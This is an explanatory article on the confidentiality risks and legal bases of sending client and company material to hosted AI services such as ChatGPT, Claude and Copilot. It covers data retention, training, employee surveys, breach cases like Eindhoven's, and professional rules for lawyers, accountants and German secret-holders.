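# Sending confidential client and company material to hosted AI services: risks, legal bases and the comparison with consultancies

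## What happens when confidential material is sent to a hosted AI service

A hosted AI service runs an AI model on computers that its provider or a cloud company controls, and people use it over the internet. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others include Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Microsoft's office software. Lawyers, consultants, engineers and accountants use these services to summarise and translate documents, draft text and write code. Because the model runs elsewhere, any text it works on has to leave the user's machine. A prompt is everything sent in one request: the typed question, any attached files and any text that connected tools fetch.

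Much of that text is confidential, and sending it raises two separate questions: whether the sender is allowed to disclose it to the provider, and how likely it is to reach someone who should not have it.

Whether someone may send confidential material to a hosted AI service depends on contracts, employers' rules, professional duties and privacy law. Tibbetts, in *Navigating Confidentiality Risks in Third-Party AI Tools*, a law-firm article from 2025, reports that non-disclosure agreements (contracts that limit who may receive information and for what purpose) increasingly forbid sharing the information with AI systems. How exposed the material is once sent depends on who holds a copy, for how long, and who can open it. In *ChatGPT and large language models*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in March 2023, David C and Paul J warned that attackers might steal stored queries,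 the provider might publish them by accident, or a company with a different attitude to privacy might buy the provider. They added that a question can be sensitive purely because of who asks it, as when a chief executive asks how best to lay off an employee.

Whether sending confidential material to a hosted AI service breaches an agreement is often a poor guide to how much it exposes the material. A consultant whose agreement bars AI tools breaches it by sending the client's figures to one, even if the provider deletes them immediately and nobody reads them. Another consultant, whose client has agreed to the use of any tool, doesn't breach the agreement by pasting the same figures into a free account that uses them for model training, but he exposes them more.

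Companies have long given cost ledgers, strategy papers and personnel data to consultants, auditors and law firms that also work for other clients, sometimes including direct competitors. The protection is mostly a contract, plus any rules the adviser has for keeping clients' information apart, and some advisers have used one client's information to benefit another. Consultancies are a fair comparison because a company that hires one has already accepted that outsiders will hold its secrets under contract. It therefore makes little sense to judge a hosted AI service against a standard of never sharing anything with outsiders. The comparison is limited, however, because a client's consent to its consultancy does not automatically extend to the consultancy's own suppliers, and because information can escape in different ways. Consultants take what they remember to the next job, while an AI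 provider holds stored copies and may train a model on them.

### The path of one document

A consultant might draft a 40-page report on a manufacturer's costs, including wages by plant, each supplier's prices and a list of sites that may close. She then attaches the file to a chat and asks for a two-page summary.

Uploading a file leaves the original on the user's laptop and creates a second copy on another system. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, ChatGPT's Mac app stores that copy in the cloud and links it to the user's account. A screenshot taken inside a chat also counts as an upload.

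What happens next varies by product. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* lists the steps for Copilot Chat, a version of Copilot that works from the web and whatever the user supplies. The uploaded file goes into the user's business OneDrive. The prompt goes to an "orchestrator", a program that coordinates safety checks and gathers input for the model. If web search is on, a few words go to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The model then receives the prompt and any search results, and generates an answer. Before showing the answer, Copilot saves it and the prompt in the employer's Exchange system, where auditors and lawyers can find them later.

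The Bing step is easy to overlook. In one Microsoft example, a user says her company is considering buying a firm called Fabrikam and asks for a financial summary. Copilot sends Bing the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", without the user's name or employer. In another, the user uploads an internal paper on clean energy and asks whether Fabrikam has announced something similar, and the search query includes the paper's theme. Bing does not receive the document itself, but different terms apply to the query than to the rest of the prompt, and a few words could be enough to reveal a client's unannounced plant closures.

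As the model processes the report, it converts the text into long lists of numbers. Providers often store these lists temporarily so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again for a follow-up question. OpenAI may keep them, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that did the processing.

Providers may keep a copy for longer in the safety logs they use to look for misuse. For customers who connect their own software to its models, OpenAI by default keeps logs that may contain prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default stores no conversation content, except for its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days of storage. An older help article, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, gives the default as deletion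 within 30 days, so a careful customer would plan for the longer period until the contract specifies otherwise. If an automated check flags the conversation as a breach of the usage rules, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years.

The chat history is the one copy the consultant can see. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that a chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or an employer's retention policy removes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. If ChatGPT has saved the report to the user's file library, deleting the chat does not delete the report.

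Connected tools can leave confidential material with companies the AI provider does not control. When an OpenAI model calls an outside company's tool, such as a database or a project tracker, that company's retention policy governs the data sent to it. Connected tools can also bring material into OpenAI's systems. If ChatGPT pulled client emails into a chat from a connected mail account, OpenAI keeps them with that chat even after the user disconnects the account.

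The employer's own records may last longest. Anthropic gives organisations a compliance interface that includes transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines in Claude Code, its programming tool, and Cowork, its assistant for office tasks. Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set a different finite period. A firm that uses the interface may therefore keep a copy of a client report for far longer than the 30 days its provider keeps a log.

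### Answering, storing and training

Producing an answer does not change a model's weights, the very large set of numbers, fixed beforehand by training, that determines its behaviour. The model therefore does not learn a report by summarising it, so summarising does not create the commonly feared risk that the model will repeat the report to the next person who asks. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, describes the models as "stateless", meaning that they store no prompts or answers. A chat seems continuous because the software sends the earlier turns again with each new question, so a third question about the cost report usually means that the model processes the report a third time.

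Training on users' conversations is a separate step that needs stored text. David C and Paul J made this distinction in 2023, but warned that providers would almost certainly use stored queries for development at some point.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its model Composer on real use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short fragments of text) from people's sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into scores. It then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, tests the adjusted model for regressions, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so text a user sends in the morning could contribute to a changed model by that evening, if the user's settings allow training.

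Training is also hard to undo. If people with a personal Claude account allow their chats to be used for training, Anthropic may keep those chats in its training systems, in de-identified form, for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Withdrawing permission or deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but it remains part of training runs already under way and models already trained. Whether anyone could then extract the client's wage figures from such a model depends on memorisation, the ability of a trained model to reproduce passages from its training data.

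Chat memory keeps notes and uses them in later conversations, which can look like learning to the user but involves no training. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on past chats, saved files and connected applications such as Gmail. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chats, so deleting the conversation about the manufacturer does not necessarily delete a memory that came out of it. If the consultant takes on a competing manufacturer next month and uses the same account, a detail from the old job could surface in the new one without any outsider's involvement. OpenAI offers a project-only setting that keeps the two jobs apart. People who merge a personal account into a company workspace bring their memories with them, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*.

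Document search doesn't change the model's weights either. The service finds relevant passages in a collection of files and adds them to the prompt. In the version Microsoft describes, the files stay where the customer put them and the service makes no duplicate store. Other designs keep some data derived from the files. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, when customers index their code, it is uploaded in small chunks and the company turns these into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Cursor does not keep the readable code after the request, but it may keep the embeddings and the file names, and a file name alone can reveal a lot.

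### Types of account

The same model can be available under very different arrangements. A consumer plan is a free or paid account under the provider's terms for individuals. A business plan is covered by commercial terms and provides either a chat application or a programming interface (API), through which a company's own software sends prompts. Organisations can also rent a model through a cloud company or buy a third party's product built on another company's model.

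| Route | Examples | Who handles the prompt | Training on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer plan | Personal ChatGPT accounts; Claude Free, Pro and Max | The provider | Possible, depending on the user's settings |
| Business plan, chat application | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise; Claude Team and Enterprise | The provider | Not by default |
| Business plan, programming interface | OpenAI API; Claude API | The provider | Not by default |
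| Cloud company | Microsoft Foundry; Amazon Bedrock | Usually the cloud company | Microsoft: only with the customer's permission or instruction |
| Third-party product | Cursor | The product's maker, then usually a model provider | Cursor: possible when the user turns Privacy Mode off |

A paid plan can still be a consumer plan. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to its paid Pro and Max plans. Claude Code falls under those terms when an employee signs in with a Pro account, but under commercial terms when she uses the company's API access. More people may also see text sent through a consumer plan. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open content from its consumer services to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

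Some organisations negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing, apart from stated exceptions. Even then, features that depend on storage may still keep data. For example, a report that a developer uploads to the file store in OpenAI's API stays there until someone deletes it or it reaches a preset expiry date.

When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, the model's maker usually has no access to the text. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies the maker's software into accounts that the maker cannot enter, so the maker does not see prompts or answers. However, AWS has a setting that lets it share customers' data with model makers, and it requires that setting for certain models. Product names don't reliably show which company handles the data. Anthropic handles it on "Claude Platform on AWS", while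 Amazon handles it on Bedrock. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages.

The company that processes a prompt can also change while the product stays the same. In January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor for Copilot, meaning a further company that a supplier uses to handle its customer's personal data. Microsoft switched Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers, but left them off in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries. In July Microsoft told administrators in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) that eligible customers' prompts could go to computers OpenAI itself runs, from 24 July, unless they opted out. Berry (2026) points out in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* that the default until then had been OpenAI models on Microsoft's own infrastructure. An employee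 who typed the same question into Copilot in May and in August may have sent it to different companies without noticing.

Third-party products add another company to the chain. Some let customers use their own account with a model provider, but Cursor still routes these requests through its own servers, which assemble the final prompt. With Zed, another code editor, the model provider's terms govern requests made with a customer's own key. For the models it supplies itself, Zed has agreements that require zero data retention, except where the provider insists on keeping a copy for safety purposes, as Anthropic does for its most capable models.

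## What employees already send, and through which accounts

In Alert Online 2026, a Dutch survey of online behaviour, 49% of workers said they use personal AI accounts or apps for their work at least sometimes (reported by Geuyen, 2026, in *Helft werknemers gebruikt privé-ai voor werk*). These are consumer plans, outside any contract the employer has with a provider. In the same survey, 35% of workers said they used AI tools without their organisation's permission or knowledge, and only 39% knew which tools their employer allowed.

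The survey's sponsor has no security product to sell. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *Cybersecurity research Alert Online 2025*, the polling firm Ipsos I&O ran the previous year's edition for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, among people aged 18 and over. Geuyen gives no sample size for 2026. Workers also reported their own behaviour, and some may not admit to breaking a rule, so the true share who use AI without permission could be higher than 35%.

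The 49% measures account use, much of which may be harmless. Someone who asks a personal ChatGPT account for a better slide title counts the same as someone who uploads a client's contracts. In answer to another question, 35% of workers said they at least sometimes shared substantive work problems with AI tools to get advice. Describing a problem can reveal a client's plans even without an attached document. Workers were also more reluctant to share personal information than workplace information.

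Uniserver's *Helft van de Gemeentemedewerkers Gebruikt AI op eigen Initiatief* (2025) reports a similar figure for local government, with 55% of Dutch municipal staff using AI tools on their own initiative, without formal guidelines or support. This is better read as an estimate by managers, because the research firm Motivaction surveyed the municipalities' IT decision-makers, who can't easily see what colleagues do on their own phones. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) repeated the figure as a fact about the workers. Uniserver commissioned the research and sells private cloud and AI services, so it benefits if municipalities worry about public ones.

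### What network traffic and breach reports add

Security companies' software inspects the traffic to AI services, so their figures don't depend on what workers or managers remember. Zscaler, one of the larger companies, examined 989.3 billion transactions between its customers and AI or machine-learning applications in 2025. Its data loss prevention software checks what employees send against rules for sensitive material, such as financial records, health data, personal data and source code. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports more than 410 million violations of those rules involving ChatGPT, 99% more than a year earlier. Another 242 million involved Codium, an AI coding assistant, which suggests that much of the material was source code.

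In these figures, a violation is any match the software found with a rule, whether or not a secret reached an AI provider. The software may have blocked the upload or mistaken made-up test data for real data, and an employee who tries the same file three times may produce three violations. There was about one ChatGPT violation for every 2,400 AI transactions of all kinds, but this ratio doesn't show what share of chats contain confidential material, because a single chat can generate many transactions.

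Palmer's headline is about sensitive data, but the 93% rise behind it seems to cover all company data that employees sent to AI tools. Some of the rise may also come from Zscaler gaining customers during the year, or from existing customers adding rules. Zscaler sells products that detect and block such uploads, and its data cover only the organisations that buy them.

Zscaler found that Grammarly, a writing checker, accounted for 38% of the transfers, against 21% for ChatGPT. Many people who would hesitate to paste a client's letter into a chatbot may not think of a writing checker as an outside recipient, although it has to receive the text to correct it. The figures Palmer gives don't separate personal from company accounts, so some of the ChatGPT violations could have come from employees on a business plan whose employer allowed them to send that material.

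Regulators hear of far fewer cases. Between the start of 2024 and October 2026, the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, received at least 77 breach reports about public employees sharing citizens' personal data with AI services, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). Of these, 49 came in 2026. The broadcaster TV 2 obtained the count by requesting access to official records. The shared data included names, national identity numbers and health information. In one case, an employee at an after-school club gave ChatGPT photographs of the children to make "fun football pictures" for the World Cup.

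The Danish count includes only uploads that someone noticed and the organisation reported, so it certainly understates how often this happens. Part of the rise may come from organisations paying more attention. A single report can also cover a very large number of files.

### Eindhoven

In the autumn of 2025, the municipality of Eindhoven in the Netherlands checked a sample of its outgoing data traffic and found that staff had uploaded personal data about residents and employees to public AI websites, including ChatGPT. Illingworth recounts the case in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, based on reports by the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant and the national broadcaster NOS.

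Most of the material came from the departments that provide care and support to residents. It included internal reports, CVs and documents under the Youth Act, the Dutch law on help for children and their families. On 23 October 2025 the municipality notified the national privacy regulator of the breach and barred staff from using public AI websites. Techzine reported that it also blocked the sites. The municipality tightened its monitoring as well. Lintermans's *Privacy and LLMs* reports that staff could still use Microsoft's Copilot inside the municipality's secured environment.

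When Omroep Brabant reported the breach in December 2025, the municipality said it could not establish how much staff had uploaded. In June 2026 NOS reported that staff had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month. NOS also reported that the municipality had asked OpenAI to delete the files, and that OpenAI had not confirmed that it had done so.

Unlike the data in the violations Zscaler reported, these documents had left the organisation. The figure covers only one month, and a check of the municipality's network would miss anything staff uploaded from a phone on a mobile connection. Nothing suggests Eindhoven was unusually careless. It found the uploads by checking its traffic, and an employer that never does so could have the same problem without knowing.

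The deletion request also shows why the type of account matters after a mistake. If Eindhoven's staff used personal accounts, the municipality had no administrator controls over them, so it could only ask its employees or OpenAI to delete the files.

### Why staff do it

Employees who send confidential material to chatbots are usually trying to get ordinary work done faster. In the spring of 2023, engineers at Samsung's semiconductor division pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT for help with errors. The following year the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received several breach reports about employees who had entered patients' or customers' data into chatbots. Its *Caution* (2024) describes people at work using chatbots to answer customers' questions and summarise large files. In one of the reported cases, a family doctor's assistant entered patients'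 private information into a program based on ChatGPT, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024).

In *AI in the Workplace*, an article for the law firm Ploum, Westhoeve (2026) likewise attributes the Eindhoven uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice. According to Dutch IT Channel's *Europese waakhond waarschuwt voor risico's van shadow AI*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has warned that unapproved AI can look like a quick way to raise productivity while the resulting leaks go unnoticed.

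Unclear rules probably contribute. Uniserver found that only about half of Dutch municipalities had an AI policy, and workers who don't know which tools are allowed can't reliably choose an approved one. Drimble's *Waarschuwing voor personeel dat met AI aan de slag gaat* (2026), a summary of the NOS report from June, adds that employers can barely see what their staff enter where rules are missing. If an employer approves no tool, a personal account is the easiest way to get a long file summarised, but none of these surveys measured how often staff use personal accounts for that reason.

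But unclear rules can't explain most of the Danish cases. In *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), the regulator Datatilsynet says that most of the organisations reporting breaches already had internal guidelines and had taken steps to make staff aware of them. Employees still uploaded documents or pasted in personal data. Some used tools their employer had forbidden, while others used permitted tools but entered personal data that the guidelines didn't allow.

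### Whether bans reduce use or move it

Datatilsynet concluded from these reports that guidelines and awareness campaigns are often not enough on their own. In June 2026, after press coverage, it began examining the use of AI in Kerteminde, a Danish municipality. Kerteminde had limited general access on its computers to one AI tool and told staff not to use it for casework or personal data. The regulator accepted that the municipality had considered the risk of staff breaking these rules, and it closed the case without further action. But it reminded Kerteminde to take suitable measures, including technical ones where necessary, because instructions and bans generally don't provide enough protection.

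Breach reports to a regulator are good evidence that a written ban doesn't stop all uploads, but they can't show how many uploads a ban prevents, because they cover only the employees who ignored it. Even if a ban cut uploads by 90%, the regulator could still receive a steady flow of reports.

Whether bans push people towards personal accounts is less clear. Alert Online found that a third of workers use AI without their employer's permission or knowledge and half use personal accounts, which is consistent with that explanation. The figures also fit a simpler one, that people brought a familiar tool to work before their employer had any policy. Settling this would take a survey of the same workers before and after a ban, which Alert Online did not do.

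Traffic monitoring alone also can't establish what employees send and through which accounts. After Eindhoven blocked public AI websites, a fall in uploads from its network could have meant either that staff had stopped or that they had switched to their phones. When Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks in May 2023, it could only ask staff not to enter company information into such tools on personal devices. People can also reach a provider through their own software. In February 2026, NL Times reported criticism of a professor in Eindhoven who had sent students' data to OpenAI through a tool he had developed. Blocking chatbot websites might not have stopped him.

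Staff have less reason to work around a block when their employer offers an approved tool, as Eindhoven did with Copilot. The Danish reports show that some will still put forbidden material into the approved tool, but this is usually easier to deal with than the same upload to a personal account, because the employer may have a contract with the provider and its own record of what the employee sent. If a ban only moved uploads to personal accounts, clients' material would be more exposed, even though the employer's traffic reports would look better.

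## Whether the client, the employer and the profession permit it

An employer can approve an AI tool for its own material, but not for a client's material unless the client has agreed. In some professions, a regulator or the criminal law sets further limits. A consultant with an approved Copilot account therefore still has to check what her firm promised the client, and a lawyer or tax preparer also has to check the profession's rules. They can send the material only if all the applicable agreements and rules allow it.

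### Reading the agreement

A consultant will usually find the limits in the non-disclosure agreement or in the engagement letter, the contract that sets out the work and the fee. Many agreements don't mention AI, but their ordinary terms often settle the question anyway. Suppose the consultant with the manufacturer's 40-page cost report works under this invented clause:

> The Consultant shall use the Confidential Information only to prepare the Cost Review. The Consultant shall not disclose the Confidential Information or make it available to anyone except its employees who need it for that purpose and subcontractors the Client has approved in writing. The Consultant shall store the Confidential Information only in the European Economic Area and shall return or destroy all copies within ten days of completing the Cost Review.

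She uploads the report through her firm's business subscription to an AI service, whose provider does not train on it, and asks for a summary. The clause permits this purpose, because the summary is part of the review, but it does not permit her to share the report with the provider, which is neither an employee nor an approved subcontractor. She has probably breached the clause once the file reaches the provider's computers, even if nobody there opens it, because the clause limits who may hold the file as well as who may read it.

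She might argue that she disclosed nothing, because software processed the text and no person learned anything. A court could accept that argument if the clause forbade only "disclosure", but it is harder to make here because she also promised not to make the information available to others.

She can also breach the storage and destruction terms. If the provider keeps the file in the United States, even briefly, she has stored it outside the permitted area. If she uploads it on the last day of the job and the provider keeps logs for 30 days, a copy will still exist 20 days after the destruction deadline. Her own firm's archive of AI sessions may hold another copy for years.

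A client that has suffered no loss may win little or nothing in damages, but it may still be able to end the contract. The consultancy may also have to admit the breach when the client asks which suppliers handled its data.

Small differences in an agreement's wording can change whether it permits the use of an AI service. Many agreements allow the consultant to share information with her "representatives". If that term includes service providers that need the information and owe duties of confidentiality at least as strict as her own, an AI provider may qualify under a business plan but probably won't under a personal account, especially if the account's terms allow training. Some agreements also require her to impose the same duties on every further subcontractor, which for Copilot could mean Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Microsoft.

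Removing the client's name may not be enough, because wages by plant are normally still confidential under the agreement even if no outsider could tell whose plants they are. The client's consent may not be enough either. The manufacturer may have promised its suppliers to keep their prices secret, and it can't waive that promise on their behalf.

Newer agreements name AI directly, with varying success. A flat ban on "AI tools" is hard to obey because it could cover a writing checker or a search function in office software. A ban on training AI models with the information still allows the consultant to use a provider that doesn't train on it, as long as the rest of the agreement lets that provider receive the file. A ban on "public" AI tools doesn't make clear whether a paid personal account counts as public.

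Conditions on the provider are easier to apply. *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, by the law professor and former appeals judge Steve Leben, describes one set from Morgan v. V2X, an employment lawsuit in Colorado. The defendant asked the court to keep confidential information out of AI tools unless the contract barred the provider from training on inputs and required it to allow their deletion. The judge granted much of the request in March 2026. A company could put the same two conditions into a non-disclosure agreement, and a consultant could check a provider's terms against them in a few minutes.

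### The employee's own position

Employees owe their employer confidentiality under their contracts, and in many countries they also owe a general duty of loyalty. Uploading the employer's own price list or source code without permission can therefore be a breach even when no client is involved. When Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023, it warned staff that they could lose their jobs for breaking the rules. When the material belongs to a client, the firm rather than the employee has usually signed the client's agreement, and the firm answers to the client for what the employee does.

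An employee who uses a personal account has accepted the provider's terms in her own name, so her employer lacks the enforceable contract with the provider that an approved account would give it. She also keeps the chat history when she leaves, perhaps for a competitor, although most employment contracts require her to return the employer's documents.

An approved account does not protect an employee who enters material that the rules exclude, as some of the Danish public employees did. Professionals also have duties that their employer can't waive. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that a junior lawyer must not use an AI tool in a way that violates her professional obligations, even if a supervisor tells her to.

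A clear policy can also shift the consequences from the firm to the individual. Leben cites Johnson v. Dunn, a 2025 Alabama case in which the law firm Butler Snow escaped sanctions because it had AI policies and had repeatedly warned its staff. The court instead sanctioned the individual lawyers who ignored those policies and warnings. The case concerned unverified AI output, but a court or regulator could apply the same reasoning to an upload that a firm's policy forbids.

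### Lawyers

US states regulate their own lawyers, mostly with rules modelled on those of the American Bar Association (ABA). Under the ABA's Model Rule 1.6, a lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the client has implicitly authorised the disclosure so that the lawyer can do the work, or a listed exception applies. The rule covers even harmless facts about a case, not only secrets.

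Formal Opinion 512, published by the ABA's ethics committee in July 2024, applies this rule to generative AI. It focuses on self-learning tools, which learn from what users enter and may use it to answer someone else. Because the output of such a tool could directly or indirectly disclose a client's information, the opinion requires lawyers to get the client's informed consent before entering that information.

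The committee saw this risk even with tools kept inside a law firm. If a tool learns from all the firm's cases, it may show one client's information to staff who work for another, despite the information barrier (the rules and technical limits) meant to prevent this. A colleague may also use the information to help a different client without realising where it came from.

To get informed consent under the opinion, the lawyer has to explain why she wants to use the tool, which kinds of information she will enter, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool will help the case. A signature or a general sentence in an engagement letter is not enough. ABA opinions are not binding, as Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* points out, and state bars and courts may take a different approach.

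State and city bars have mostly built on the same distinction between tools. The New York City Bar's 2024 opinion requires consent for systems that share what users enter or use it for their own purposes, and gives ChatGPT as an example, according to NY Daily Record (2024). The opinion treats "closed systems" that work from a firm's own protected databases differently, although the firm must still protect confidentiality internally. The ChatGPT example is now out of date, because the product's terms depend on the plan. A 2025 Washington State opinion instead separates consumer tools from tools whose providers contractually promise confidentiality, which is closer to what determines the risk.

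California's guidance, which the State Bar's trustees approved in May 2026, bars lawyers from entering confidential client information into a tool that may present material risks to confidentiality or security, unless the client gives informed consent. Lawyers may not rely on marketing assurances alone when they check a tool, and they must follow any limits the client sets on AI. The guidance also covers AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves and may have standing access to a firm's email and client files. A badly configured agent could carry information from one client's case into another's. Lawyers may not let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.

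The State Bar has also proposed adding AI to the binding rules. A comment in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) would define "reveal" to include exposing confidential information to a technological system where this creates a substantial risk that the system or another user may access, retain or use it in a way inconsistent with the lawyer's duty. A lawyer could therefore "reveal" a document even if nobody reads it. Not every upload would count, because the risk must be substantial, and the lawyer would assess it from the provider's retention, training, security and access practices. The proposed rule is therefore more flexible than the consultant's clause, which depends only on who the provider is. Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct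 Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Other bars continue to add guidance. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, have separate guidelines on confidentiality, conflicts of interest and AI agents. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, recognises that lawyers may soon be unable to switch off AI features in ordinary software. Where clients can't realistically opt out, it encourages lawyers to rely on business-grade safeguards instead.

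### Accountants and tax preparers

US accountants who follow the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) may not disclose a client's confidential information without the client's specific consent. When they use an outside service provider, instead of getting consent they can sign a contract that obliges the provider to keep the information confidential and satisfy themselves that it has suitable procedures to prevent a leak. A business subscription to an AI service could meet this test, but a free account under standard consumer terms probably would not.

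Under the code, accountants should also tell clients, preferably in writing, before they give confidential information to an outside provider that helps with professional work. They don't have to do so for administrative support, such as record storage or software hosting. A hosted AI service could count as either. It resembles hosting if it only stores a ledger, but if it analyses the ledger and drafts the accountant's findings, a client might reasonably expect to know who is involved in the work.

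Tax returns are subject to a stricter law. Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for a tax preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose information supplied for a return, or to use it for anything other than preparing the return, unless an exception applies. The maximum penalty is normally a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. A separate civil penalty of $250 per disclosure applies even without knowledge or recklessness. The regulations define disclosure as making the information known to any person "in any manner whatever", so it is probably a weak defense that nobody at the AI provider looked at it.

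One exception lets a preparer send information without consent to another preparer in the United States, including firms whose software people use to prepare or file returns. The exception doesn't cover "substantive determinations", meaning analysis, interpretation or application of the law. A preparer might therefore need consent to ask a model whether the client may deduct a home office, but not to ask it to add up receipts. It is also unclear whether the maker of a general-purpose chatbot counts as a preparer. If the provider processes the data abroad, the regulations generally require consent before the information leaves the country.

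To be valid, consent must come before the disclosure and identify the information, the recipient and the purpose. For individual income tax returns, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) prescribes some of the wording and requires the consent to be a separate document. Consent to one provider may not cover another, so a preparer whose software supplier changes AI models has to check whether the recipient has changed too.

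*IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility issued guidelines on generative AI for tax professionals in June 2026. Such guidelines can't relax the statute. As a practical test, de la Fe (2026) asks firm owners in *What to Settle Before Client Tax Data Touches AI* whether they have decided in writing where client data may go. A firm that hasn't decided this can hardly name the recipient on a consent form.

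### Professional secrecy in Germany

German criminal law protects professional secrets much more broadly. Under section 203 of the Criminal Code, a lawyer, doctor, tax adviser or auditor who discloses a client's or patient's secret without authority faces up to a year in prison or a fine, and up to two years if they act for payment. Prosecutors generally need a complaint from the person affected. Section 203 does not list management consultants, so the same cost report may be protected by criminal law when an auditor holds it but only by contract when a consultant does.

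For years German lawyers disputed whether ordinary IT outsourcing broke this law. Parliament responded in 2017 by allowing professionals to disclose secrets to outside helpers, but only as far as the helpers need them for their work. The professional must bind those helpers to secrecy. A professional who fails to do so commits an offence if one of the helpers then discloses a secret.

Section 43e of the Federal Lawyers' Act also requires lawyers to choose the provider carefully and make a written agreement that warns of the criminal penalties and limits the provider to the secrets it needs. If the provider works abroad, the secrets generally need protection there comparable to Germany's. A lawyer who accepts a chatbot's standard consumer terms is unlikely to have met these requirements.

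Under the same section, a German lawyer can use a general service for the whole office without asking each client, but needs the client's consent for a service that directly serves a single case, such as an expert's report. An AI subscription for the whole office looks like a general service, while a tool bought to analyse the documents in one lawsuit looks more like the expert's report.

### What advisory firms tell their clients

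Most engagement letters are private, so there is little public evidence of what advisers now tell clients about AI. One case became public because a Deloitte Australia report, which cost the government A$440,000, contained invented references. Deloitte gave a partial refund in 2025. The original report had not mentioned AI, so readers learned only from the corrected version that the team had used an OpenAI model, running on the government department's own Microsoft cloud account. The material seems to have stayed under the client's own arrangements, so confidentiality was probably not the main problem.

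Bars are pushing lawyers towards earlier disclosure. California's guidance requires lawyers to consider telling clients that they intend to use AI, how they will use it, and its risks and benefits. *Consumer AI tools put confidentiality at risk*, in the Daily Journal, recommends tailoring disclosures to the adviser's actual use. Telling a client only that "we may use AI tools" leaves out the useful facts, which are the product, the type of account, the companies that will handle the material and how long they will keep it.

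A consultancy can truthfully promise that no AI provider will train on its client's data and still put the client's documents into its own search tool. In 2023, McKinsey introduced an internal assistant called Lilli to search more than 100,000 of the firm's documents and interview transcripts. A tool like this could show one client's material to a team working for another client unless the firm keeps that material out. A client concerned about this should ask what the consultancy does with the material, as well as what its AI provider does.

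### Whether the client has to give specific permission

Lawyers disagree about whether sending client information to a well-protected AI service needs the client's specific consent. Leben argues that it usually doesn't, starting from the part of Rule 1.6 that allows disclosures the client has implicitly authorised. In 1999 the ABA's committee allowed lawyers to use unencrypted email even though the provider's administrators could open it, because federal law and the providers' own policies limited that access. The committee noted that postal companies reserve the right to inspect parcels, and nobody thinks this makes the post unsuitable for confidential letters. Later opinions accepted cloud storage on similar grounds.

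Leben thinks an AI provider with limited access to prompts is in the same position. Either the lawyer hasn't revealed anything, or the client has implicitly allowed the disclosure. He reads Opinion 512 as requiring consent only for tools whose design could lead them to disclose one client's information in their output.

Leben also makes an argument based on the cost of safeguards. Under the official comment to Rule 1.6, lawyers should weigh the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of disclosure without further safeguards, the cost and difficulty of those safeguards, and their effect on the lawyer's work. They don't have to eliminate all risk. A lawyer with thousands of pages of medical records and a close deadline could upload only the records she needs to a separate workspace, have the tool replace the names in its summaries, and then delete the workspace. Leben thinks these steps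 should count even if she can't afford the most secure business plan.

The ethics lawyer Jeanne Huey, cited by Leben, reads the same opinion more strictly. She understands it to call for informed consent before lawyers put any client information into a prompt, even in a firm's closed system. The committee's concern about tools that carry information between colleagues gives her reading some support. The email comparison doesn't address that concern, because a mail server never uses one client's letter to answer a question about another client. A hosted model doesn't do this either if it doesn't train on prompts and has no memory or search index shared between clients, so whether the comparison holds depends on how the firm has set up the tool.

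For ordinary material in a business plan with these protections, Leben's reading fits the text of Rule 1.6 better. Relying on it alone is still risky for a lawyer because, as he acknowledges, no formal ethics opinion has yet explicitly stated his conclusion. His case is weaker for consumer plans, where a user's setting may be all that prevents training on the material. He also accepts that highly sensitive material may require consent, a more secure service or no AI at all.

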